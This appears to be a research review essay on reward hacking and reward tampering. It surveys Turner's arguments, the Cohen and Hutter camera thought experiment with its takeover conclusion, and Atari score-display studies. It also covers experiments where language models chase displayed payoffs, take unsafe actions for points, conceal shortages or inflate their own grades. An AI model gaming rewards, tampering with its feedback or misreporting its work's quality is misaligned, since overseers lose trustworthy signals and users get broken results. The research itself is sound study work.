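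Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a learned model of the environment, and he holds it less firmly elsewhere. He exempts AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as choosing whatever maximises its expected reward, but doubts that real training produces anything close to it. He also sets aside proofs that certain algorithms reach the optimal policy, because these rely on conditions, such as thorough exploration, that a real agent can't safely meet. For agents that plan, he suspects the answer depends on how much of their computation is search done when they act. In 2022 he had not yet analysed what happens when the agent starts out as a language model.

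He also accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and that an agent that pressed the reward button by chance early in training would become more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. A visible score also complicates his argument. The robot in his example has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a robot that watches a number rise after each success could form them.

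### His reply about reward hacking

By 2025, language models were regularly passing tests by cheating, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 argument. He replied that December that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to produce a well-rewarded answer, for example by writing the expected test results into its code. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible value. Turner says that his argument concerned reward optimization, and that nearly all the reward hacking people have observed is specification gaming.

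Turner's main evidence is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, which gave a model chances to modify its own reward function after a series of tasks that encouraged milder cheating. By his count, the model modified it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He acknowledges that this is evidence about tampering. A model could still pursue reward without changing its reward function. He also says nobody knows how to test reliably why a model acted as it did. When a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

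Turner withdrew one of his earlier arguments, that training can't strengthen reward-seeking thoughts because an agent knows nothing about reward early on. Language models have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Partly for this reason, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He also notes that this text describes clever AI systems as pursuing reward, and models might come to act out the description. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimization spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a published system that had to choose between getting more reward and doing the task would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to act on the reward signal itself, and to have learned this without instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward.

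That is a demanding standard, and an agent could fall well short of it while still pursuing a visible signal. A coding agent that writes the expected results into its program is acting to pass the tests, even though this fails the task. The customer's software doesn't work, whether or not the agent cares about the number for its own sake. Turner's argument is therefore more relevant to what such an agent would do next, such as whether it would attack the grading program, than to whether it will cheat on the tests.

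The boundary between his two categories is also uncertain. In the discussion, one reader described a model that was supposed to make a function run quickly and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero, which looked to the reader like an attack on the reward itself. Another would class the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and so call this specification gaming. A third said that OpenAI's o3 model seemed to want to "solve the task", but with an idea of the task that was closer to what earns reward than to what people intend.

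### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2022 by considering an agent that explicitly plans to get reward. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends its reading to the agent as the reward.

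In the agent's experience, its reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number reaching the camera, so either one could be what determines the reward. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, these two hypotheses predict the same rewards, and more experience of the same kind can't show which is right. An agent that starts out giving the camera hypothesis a probability of 10% will still give it 10% after a million ordinary observations.

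The agent can test the box hypothesis against the camera hypothesis by holding a piece of paper with a different number up to the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the reward should be 0.6 under the box hypothesis and 1 under the camera hypothesis. The reward is 1, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees, whatever the state of the world.

Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Let $c$ be the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, $b$ the number on the box and $N$ the number of steps it cares about. If the camera hypothesis is right, the paper raises the reward on each step by $1-b$, so the expected gain is

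$$c\,(1-b)\,N.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, the gain is 0.04 for an agent that considers one step and 4 for an agent that considers a hundred. If finding a pen and paper reduces the agent's reward by 1 point, only the second agent will do it. This calculation resembles the earlier one for the value of a display, except that here the agent has to act to get the information.

The argument requires an agent that forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward and doesn't start with a strong conviction that only the box counts. The agent must also choose its actions by predicting reward over a long period, test its hypotheses when it gives up little by doing so, and be able to interfere with its own feedback. Cohen and Hutter also conclude that such an agent would endanger humanity, because it could always use more energy to protect its camera from interference. That conclusion further requires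 that the agent could gain that much power and would defeat people who tried to stop it.

In an online exchange with Cohen, a critic questioned whether forming a hypothesis leads an agent to act on it. The critic argued that a monk may understand that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, and may still decline them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen replied that if a game-playing agent learns what counts as success from the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, it is optimising reward, whatever its deeper motives. The critic answered that a player who wants to win without cheating would behave differently from one who wants reward from any source.

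They disagree, in effect, about which kind of agent training will produce. An agent that infers its aim from its past rewards has a reason to run the paper experiment. An agent that already has an aim from training can understand the experiment without wanting to run it. Turner's 2022 argument is about agents that get their aims from training, while the agent with the camera is close to the theoretical reward-maximiser that he exempts.

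The agent can compare its hypotheses only because it observes its reward after holding up the paper. If only the training algorithm received the reward, the agent would see the number on the paper but wouldn't learn whether it had been rewarded. Training could still strengthen the use of paper if the agent happened to try it, but this would be slower, taking many episodes.

### Responding to a signal and controlling it

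*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to work out which parts of its environment an agent might benefit from influencing. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles represent everything else. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

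The dotted arrows determine what an agent can respond to, but the solid arrows also matter for what it has reason to influence. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. If every chain from a signal to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the signal is to make it more informative.

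| Signal | Can the agent respond to it? | What could the agent gain by influencing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the rewarded shortcut, chosen before the episode | Yes | Nothing, because its actions come too late |
| Copy of the score, while the training program keeps the real total | Yes | At most, better information |
| Camera image from which the program computes the reward | Yes | Possibly a higher reward |
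| Reward file that the agent can overwrite but not read | No | Possibly a higher reward |

An agent that maximises reward has no reason to inflate a copy of its score, since a false number could only mislead its own later decisions. But it may have a reason to overwrite the file that determines its reward, even if it has never seen that file. Whether an agent can see a signal is separate from whether it can change it, so hiding the signal doesn't by itself remove the incentive to tamper with it.

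The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because a chain of arrows shows only that an incentive is possible. They also describe what a reward-maximising agent would have an incentive to do, whereas a trained policy may have learned to pursue something else. For example, a robot that has learned to pursue the number on its display might inflate that number in a new setting where it is only a copy of the score, even though doing so wouldn't increase its reward.

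Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid in which an agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The agent's reward is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal}),$$

where each $\theta$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. At the start, the settings wrongly reward rocks and penalise diamonds. They become correct if the agent visits a user standing on the grid, but the agent can also switch each setting by walking onto a particular square. The best plan for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to set both to $+1$ and collect everything. One diamond and one rock then earn 2 points, although the designers' own settings would give $1 - 1 = 0$.

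*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* reports an experiment with this game in which a standard reinforcement learning agent soon learned to tamper. It collected more reward than an agent of a different design, but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

The other agent used *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. It judges every plan by its current reward function, so a plan gets no extra credit for changing that function later. But if the agent considers that its later self will follow whichever function is in force then, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid, it would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores this effect on its later behavior when planning does not avoid the user or touch the settings, and collects diamonds as intended. Their result assumes that the reward function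 depends only on the state of the task and has no direct effect on the rest of the world.

An agent can also tamper with the reward function's input instead of the function itself, as with the piece of paper in front of the camera. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds onto its own camera lens, and the reward function counts them as real. The pictures also obstruct the agent's view, because it navigates with the same camera. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent therefore has less incentive to corrupt an observation it shares with the reward function. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one with pictures of diamonds and still see where it is going.

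## Game agents with the score on the screen

Agents that learn video games from pixels can usually see the score, because the game draws it on the screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and clearing the wall brings up a second one. The screen then looks the same as it did at the start, except for the score. The best agents of the time reached about 450 points out of a possible 896. In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor suspected that agents relied on the score pixels and therefore failed to treat the second wall like the first. They suggested training an agent that couldn't see the score.

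### Circling for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

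This is a clear case of reward hacking, but the agent could have learned the same behaviour with the score hidden, even though it looks like it was chasing the number on the screen. The score was the reward, so training strengthened whatever steering hit more targets. To repeat the circle, the agent needs to see the boat and the targets, but it doesn't need to see the total, because the boat's next turn should be the same at 4,000 points as at 9,000.

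OpenAI doesn't report a run with the score hidden or altered, so we can't tell from this case whether the agent was reading the score. As remedies, OpenAI suggests human demonstrations, human feedback and experience of similar games. These would all change how the agent learns what to aim for without changing the display.

### Changing the score in Amidar

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) altered the displayed score while an agent played Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. They trained the agent for 40 million iterations with A2C, a policy-gradient method in which a network both chooses actions and estimates future reward.

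They first made *saliency maps*, heat maps that show how strongly a network's output responds to changes in each part of the image. The figure marking the agent's position was almost always bright, but the score was often just as bright. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with higher reward or, since Amidar is deterministic, memorised which moves go with which scores.

To test whether the score mattered, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. They changed the score in four ways and kept the board, player and enemies the same.

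| Change | What the agent saw |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | The score returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | A new random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | The same number, between 0 and 200, for the whole game |
| Falling | A score that started at 3,000 and lost 1 to 20 points at every step |

Atrey and colleagues followed the first 1,000 steps of play and averaged over 50 samples. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. They say that the resets and the random numbers, which scramble the order of the scores, harmed performance in particular. They plot the losses but don't state their size.

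The agent was therefore using the score, since an agent that ignored the display would have played as well as before. How it used the score is less clear, because if it had memorised its moves and used the score to keep its place in the game, a frozen score should have hurt its play as well as a scrambled one. The experiment is also weak evidence about whether the agent wanted a high score, because the agent never had to choose between raising the number and playing well.

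### Why the heat maps missed the damage

The score's brightness on the heat maps followed much the same course under all four changes as in an ordinary game, even though the agent's results differed. Atrey and colleagues compared the change in reward with the change in brightness, and for one type of map the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. These are weak correlations, and even the strongest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. They describe all but one as statistically insignificant in the main text, but their appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four.

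A heat map shows how much altering part of a frame changes the network's output. It doesn't show whether the new action is a mistake, or how serious the mistake is. A wrong turn in an empty passage does little harm, while a wrong turn towards an enemy can end the game, yet the two could look equally bright. Blurring or covering pixels also produces images that the game would never draw, as Atrey and colleagues point out. By contrast, editing the score in ToyBox produces a normal frame with different digits.

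Heat maps can still reveal a cue that a network depends on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert player would probably make. They trained some networks to predict the expert's moves with these hints and others with random ones, and the heat maps for the two groups were clearly different. But to learn how a cue affects an agent's play, researchers have to change the cue and watch what the agent does.

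By 2019, few researchers had tested their claims about saliency maps with further experiments. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 of the 46 had further experimental support. The claim about Breakout's score pixels had none. One of the supported claims was about Ms. Pac-Man, where researchers suspected that an agent had memorised its route. They placed an extra pellet beside the agent's usual path, and the agent went past without eating it.

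### The score as a clock

An agent that has memorised a route can use the score without having a high score as its goal. Suppose a maze game plays out the same way every time, and the player always has 40 points at the second crossroads and 90 at the third. The agent can then find its way by turning left at 40 and right at 90. If the game counted down from 1,000 instead, turning left at 960 would work equally well. Such an agent depends heavily on the display, but only to track how far it has got.

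Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of dependence in Sonic the Hedgehog, a game where the character runs from left to right. Their agents trained on a benchmark from *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which rewards distance travelled to the right and adds a bonus for finishing the level. The on-screen score tends to rise as the character advances, but it is not the reward.

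Heat maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer, so Song and colleagues retrained the agent with only the scoreboard visible. It couldn't see Sonic, the ground or the enemies, but it still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. Because the levels ran the same way each time, the agent could learn which buttons to press from the scoreboard alone.

They then blacked out the scoreboard during training and tested the agents on 11 levels they had never seen. Average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are about two and three standard deviations. A rule such as "jump at 12 seconds" works badly on a new level, and an agent can't learn it as easily without the scoreboard.

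The heat maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as Sonic runs forwards and so indicate progress too. This highlighting is not evidence that the agent wanted the clouds to move.

### Training with and without the display

The Sonic study is one of the few to train the same agent both with and without the display. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made a similar comparison while examining which parts of the screen reward models used when trained to predict a game's reward.

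In Seaquest, a submarine game, the model relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the model could detect a point without reading the digits. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late, and the model relied on the ball instead. Removing the score made the Seaquest predictions much noisier but did not affect the Breakout predictions. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing score displays when testing this kind of model, because tasks outside games rarely have a counter to copy.

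They also trained agents on each game's true reward for 10 million steps, with these results:

| Game | Score displayed | Score removed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 360.3 | 258.5 |
| Seaquest | 1,746 | 934 |

The agents that could see the score did better, by 39% in Breakout and 87% in Seaquest, but displaying the score made results worse in Sonic. These findings may be compatible, because Michaud and colleagues tested their agents on the game they had trained on, where a memorised route still works, while the Sonic agents faced new levels. The display may also help an agent estimate how many points are still to come.

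Michaud and colleagues give one figure for each condition and don't report the number of runs or how much they varied. Reinforcement learning results can differ a lot from run to run, so some of the gap may be due to chance. The comparison also measured only how well the agents played, so even a large, reliable gain would show that the display was useful but not that the agents had come to value a high number.

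Later researchers have often removed the score display as a precaution. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber, Demmler and colleagues cropped the score and remaining lives out of Pac-Man and Space Invaders so that people in their user study couldn't easily tell which agent was scoring higher. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks the same regions in several Atari games because they "shouldn't be the major factor affecting the policies".

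Shortcuts remain a problem in newer agents. Some agents receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, which should make irrelevant details easier to ignore. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that this helped mainly when a game's appearance changed. The agents could still fall back on shortcuts when the game worked differently.

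*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models that take images and text as input and had no training on the benchmark. The models played 20 Atari games and received short messages when they gained or lost points or lost a life. Removing the messages had mixed and mostly small effects. In Breakout, the screen may show no ball after a lost life, and the model has to serve to continue. A message about the lost life could prompt it to serve instead of waiting indefinitely. The models weren't trained with these messages, so the comparison can't show whether training on a visible reward leads a model to pursue it.

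A direct test would train the same agent many times with the score on the screen and many times without it, then give both groups a way to raise the displayed number while doing worse at the game. No one appears to have published such an experiment on game agents. The closest comparisons, from 2019 and 2020, used much smaller networks than today's language-model agents.

### Agents that refill their own satisfaction signal

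Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents a way to change the signal itself. Each agent had three "needs": to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. The needs grew over time, events in the game relieved them, and the agent could see their current levels. With needs $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ between 0 and 1, the agent's overall *drive* was

$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2.$$

At each step, the agent received the fall in drive, $D_t - D_{t+1}$, in addition to its reward for the task. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

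$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0.$$

Each need started at 0.5, so $D_0 = 3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. An agent could earn at most 0.75 this way, however often it relieved its needs. Some researchers regard capped rewards like this one as safer because they limit how much an agent can gain by exploiting them.

The two tasks, DoorKey and KeyCorridor, were set in small grid worlds. In both, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door. It then had to reach a goal in DoorKey or pick up a ball in KeyCorridor. Some agents also had a reset action that set all three needs to zero.

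Using the reset on the first step earns the full 0.75. After that, a reset only recovers what the agent has since lost. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps. The drive is then 0.03, so the agent has lost 0.03, and a reset returns that amount.

The best plan is therefore to solve the task and use the reset once or twice along the way. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that on every one, a plan of this kind was worth at least 1.46, nearly twice what an agent could earn without solving the task. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, rarely learned such a plan.

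| Task | Runs solved with the reset | Runs solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In one DoorKey setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone. All 20 succeeded when the satisfaction signal was added, but only 1 did when the agents also had the reset, which let them refill the signal themselves.

The agents mostly behaved almost at random rather than pressing the reset over and over. In the four DoorKey settings, they typically used it on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing uniformly among its seven actions. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. Metoyer suspects that even random resets keep the needs low enough to collect most of the 0.75, and that these frequent rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The study didn't test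 this explanation.

The result also shows a limit of reasoning from incentives. In a simplified DoorKey grid, the option to reset was worth only 0.012 or 0.048 to an optimal agent, depending on how fast the needs grew. The causal diagrams described earlier would show a possible incentive to use the reset, but not that a learning agent would fail at the task because of it.

Visibility may not have been the cause, because all the agents could see their needs and Metoyer ran no comparison in which they couldn't. Using the reset also changed the actual reward, whereas the Sonic scoreboard was only a display.

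Some agents without the reset found another way to relieve a need, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. In one DoorKey setting, none of 20 runs ended up doing this when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Metoyer examined the habit more closely at 1/20, where agents with the habit lost reward overall because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents sometimes repeated the pick-up early in training, but nearly all of them stopped.

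Metoyer then charged the agents for each reset in one DoorKey setting:

| Cost per reset | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed with a reset penalty of 0.1, but all 20 solved the task. Seven of the agents still used the reset at least once per episode on average, and learning was slower than without the reset. In the simplified grid, an optimal agent stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the change came somewhere between a penalty just below that threshold and one well above it.

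## Language models shown payoffs, grades and grader comments

Che and Wu ran an experiment on language models that comes close to the one missing for games. They used reinforcement learning to train models in MoneyWorld, an artificial environment with a display showing the model what it stands to gain. The trained models sacrificed the real task to pursue the displayed payoff, while models that never saw the display stayed honest.

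### What the models learned in MoneyWorld

Suppose a model runs a stockroom and can either report a shortage or conceal it. A dashboard shows a payoff of 3 for reporting and 9 for concealing, and training rewards the model with whatever the dashboard shows. After enough training, the model conceals shortages. It may have learned to conceal shortages in particular, or to take whichever action has the larger number next to it. Researchers can find out which by swapping the numbers, giving the model a different kind of work or removing the dashboard.

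| What the model has learned | Numbers swapped | Different kind of work | Dashboard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal shortages | Still conceals | The habit doesn't apply | Still conceals |
| Take the action with the larger number | Reports | Takes the better-paid action | Has no number to follow |

Che and Wu's models behaved as if they had learned to choose the option with the larger number. They followed the displayed payoffs wherever the researchers changed them, and they also sought the displayed payoff in domains left out of training.

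The MoneyWorld result is stronger evidence than the Amidar experiment, which showed that the agent used the score but not for what purpose. In MoneyWorld, changing the display changed the models' choices in a predictable direction. A model that used the display only to track its progress would have no reason to switch to whichever action now had the higher payoff.

The models that never saw the display may have been honest because they had no way to learn which action earned more reward, as with the four shortcuts. But if concealing shortages always earned more reward, a model could learn to do it without seeing the display, just as the Llama model learned to write "Tuesday". Hiding a display during training therefore protects a model only from incentives it couldn't discover some other way.

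Che and Wu also qualify their conclusion, saying that models learn greed "when following such a channel pays". The experiment doesn't show that a model will start pursuing a number merely because it is visible.

### How money tasks affected safety decisions

The habit also changed how the models handled safety. Che and Wu trained a model only on harmless tasks about money, then had it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. Without a dashboard, the model always chose the safe action. It switched to the unsafe action whenever a dashboard showed a payoff for it, and switched back once the researchers hid the dashboard. They found the same effect in models of different sizes and families.

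It may seem odd that training with no safety content could do this. A simple sketch, which is not Che and Wu's own, shows one way it could happen. Let $\Delta$ be the displayed payoff of the unsafe action minus that of the safe one, let $w$ be the weight the model gives to displayed payoffs, and let 5 be the strength of its existing aversion to the unsafe action. The model takes the unsafe action with probability

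$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\Delta - 5)}}.$$

Before the money training, $w$ is zero and the probability is 0.7%. Suppose the money tasks raise $w$ to 4. A dashboard that offers 3 extra points for the unsafe action then raises the probability to 99.9%. Hiding the dashboard sets $\Delta$ to zero, and the probability falls back to 0.7%. The aversion stays at 5 throughout, but after training the displayed points can outweigh it.

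A safety test without a dashboard would not reveal this problem, just as a test without annotations would not have revealed the earlier models' reliance on them. In the sketch, hiding the dashboard from a trained model leaves $w$ at 4, so the unsafe choices return as soon as the model is shown another dashboard. Training the model without the dashboard might have kept $w$ at zero.

Che and Wu call the behaviour *reward-channel addiction*. The name fits in that the models gave up the task for the payoff. But when the researchers hid the display, the model returned to the safe action, whereas a person with an addiction goes looking for the drug when it is absent. The behaviour looks more like a trained response to a cue.

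The result is some evidence against Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't make models optimise reward for its own sake, because the MoneyWorld models acted on the signal itself, even in new domains. But they learned this in an environment that rewarded following the signal, and Turner has always accepted that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and choices lead to it. A model could also choose the larger number because it has learned that a dashboard shows what its employer wants. Changing the displayed figures doesn't distinguish this motive from a desire for the number, since both would lead the model to follow the new figures.

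### Telling an agent to maximise its score

Che and Wu warn that training very capable AI systems to optimise business targets or profit and loss could be dangerous. A company that shows a sales dashboard to an agent whose weights no longer change isn't repeating the MoneyWorld experiment, although the agent might already have learned elsewhere to follow dashboards.

The agents in *GRACE-DS* (2026) do data-science tasks and receive a process score that combines performance, planning and code. Separate hidden tests measure the quality of the final result. The researchers instructed some agents to maximise the process score. They disclosed the scoring criteria to one group and withheld them from another, with 480 runs for each. The instructions raised the process score marginally at best, and the agents' results on the hidden tests got worse.

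An agent can know that it should aim for a high score, and even know the scoring criteria, without being able to raise its score much. Reinforcement learning could overcome this limit by having the agent try many approaches and strengthening those that work. The instructions still did some harm, because the agents neglected the final result for almost no gain in score.

### Models that grade their own answers

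A model has the most control over a signal when it writes the signal itself. Some training methods already use a model's judgements of its own work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model's criticisms of its own answers help to produce training data. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) examined what happens when a model's grade for its own answer becomes its reward. *Wireheading* here means reward tampering. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated themselves through electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres.

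Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external measure of the answer |
| Honest | Yes | An external measure of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The external measure for the summaries was ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

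The difference was largest for summaries. In the Control condition, Llama's reward and accuracy were both about 0.20, because the external measure determined both. In the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. On average, grades in this condition exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompt, so the model couldn't tell from its input whether its grade would count. It could see the grade it had written in both conditions. The experiment therefore tests control over the reward more than its visibility.

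A model can learn to inflate its grades without understanding that they determine its reward. The method, REINFORCE, is a basic policy-gradient algorithm. If the model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and then gives it grade $g$, the update is proportional to

$$(r-b)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x, y)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a running average of recent rewards. In the Selfgrade condition, $r$ equals $g$. Suppose the average is 0.7. A grade of 1 then produces a factor of 0.3, which makes high grades more likely, and a grade of 0.5 produces a factor of −0.2, which makes low grades less likely. High grades spread just as the word "Tuesday" did.

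### Why the answers got worse too

Africa and Ting prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises its reward will always manipulate the measurement. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, manipulation must always be available and always earn 1, and honest work must earn at most some amount $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1. The advantage of manipulating on a given step is then at least

$$1 - r_{\text{task}}.$$

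If honest work earns at most 0.2, for example, manipulation earns at least 0.8 more. This advantage doesn't depend on how much the agent values future rewards, because the agent can manipulate the measurement on every later step whatever it does now. By working honestly for one step, it gives up only the difference in reward on that step.

The proof explains the high grades, but it doesn't imply that the answers will get worse. A good summary with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1, as with the cleaning robot and the locked bin. Whether the model keeps its skill therefore depends on other influences.

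The update formula suggests how a model could lose it. The same factor, $r-b$, multiplies the changes to both the answer and the grade. If a poor summary happens to get a high grade, training makes that summary more likely. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, the running average is also close to 1, so the factor is close to zero and training does little to correct the problem.

Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that a sufficiently capable model may treat doing the task and inflating its grade as two sources of reward that add together. But in the Selfgrade condition, a correct answer earns no extra reward unless the model grades correct answers higher, so Mistral may simply have kept an ability it already had.

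### How much of the inflation came from reward

In the Honest condition, where the grades didn't affect the reward, models still graded their summaries about 0.55 above their accuracy. Africa and Ting attribute this to overconfidence, but ROUGE may also explain some of it. A good summary can get a low ROUGE score because it uses different words from the reference, so a model that gave it 0.75 might be judging its quality reasonably well. The Honest training didn't reward models for matching their grades to the ROUGE score.

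Control over the reward therefore accounts for a gap of about 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. If the summaries in the Honest condition were about as accurate as Llama's in the Control condition, roughly 0.15 of this gap came from worse summaries and 0.22 from higher grades.

Africa and Ting found more inflation for summaries than for film reviews, and suggest that models turn to manipulation sooner when a task is ambiguous because they expect less from honest work. The way inflation is measured could also produce the difference. A model can't grade itself above 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that gives itself full marks on everything has an inflation of 0.95 if its accuracy is 0.05, but only 0.20 if its accuracy is 0.80.

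The experiment used two fairly small models and an easy form of manipulation, and Africa and Ting don't report how many times they repeated each run. Their comparison still supports separating a model's grade from its reward, since the Honest models showed little or no inflation on arithmetic and film reviews. They caution that this separation may not be enough for more capable models. A model that knew people would read its grades might inflate them to win trust or influence decisions about its deployment, which the experiment didn't test.

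### Revising an answer after reading its score

A model can also revise its answer in response to an external grade. Suppose a model writes a product description, and an automatic grader gives it 6 out of 10. The model adds some confident claims and gets 8, so it adds more and gets 9. It can work out what raises its score from the earlier drafts and scores in its input, without any change to its weights. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* notes that reward hacking can occur this way while a model is in use, and that researchers call it *in-context reward hacking*.

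Revision against a score can improve the work as well. Let the score be $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the real quality of a draft and $e$ is the grader's error. Suppose the model writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If $q$ and $e$ vary independently and follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the share of the expected gain in score that reflects real quality is

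$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

If quality and error have the same standard deviation, half of the gain in score is real, but if the error's standard deviation is twice as large, only a fifth is. In both cases, the chosen draft is better on average than one picked at random, although the score overstates the improvement. Quality falls when changes that please the grader also damage the work, such as when the model deletes an accurate warning because the grader prefers a confident tone.

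If the system clears the text, the model loses what it has learned about this grader. Training can make the habit last. Suppose each episode now consists of a draft, its score and one revision, and the model can revise in two ways. Correcting a factual error raises both the score and the quality by 1. Adding confident claims raises the score by 3 and leaves the quality unchanged. If the model adds claims with probability $p$ and corrects the error otherwise, and the final score is the reward, the gradient for adding claims is

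$$p(1-p)(3-1) = 2\,p(1-p).$$

Training therefore strengthens the habit of adding claims. If a separate, accurate check of quality sets the reward, the gradient is $p(1-p)(0-1) = -p(1-p)$, and training weakens the habit. The model receives the same score after its first draft in both cases, but how it learns to use that score depends on which grader sets the reward.

Training that rewards the improvement between drafts would favour a bad first draft. A model that deliberately starts at 3 and then reaches 9 gains 6 points, while one that goes from 7 to 9 gains only 2.

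In an early study, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues let several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, try tasks repeatedly and reflect on the feedback. Some models found ways to game the tasks without any change to their weights. The researchers also trained GPT-4o-mini on highly rewarded answers from this process, and in very rare cases it then edited its own reward function.

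### What written comments add to learning

A score of zero shows a model that its answer was wrong, but a comment can also show where the mistake was. This difference matters most for hard problems. In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts each problem several times. GRPO multiplies each attempt's update by its *advantage*, which depends on how far the attempt's reward is above or below the average for the group. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

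If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. With a success rate of 1%, all attempts in a group of eight fail 92% of the time. If a comment raised the success rate to 20%, they would all fail only 17% of the time.

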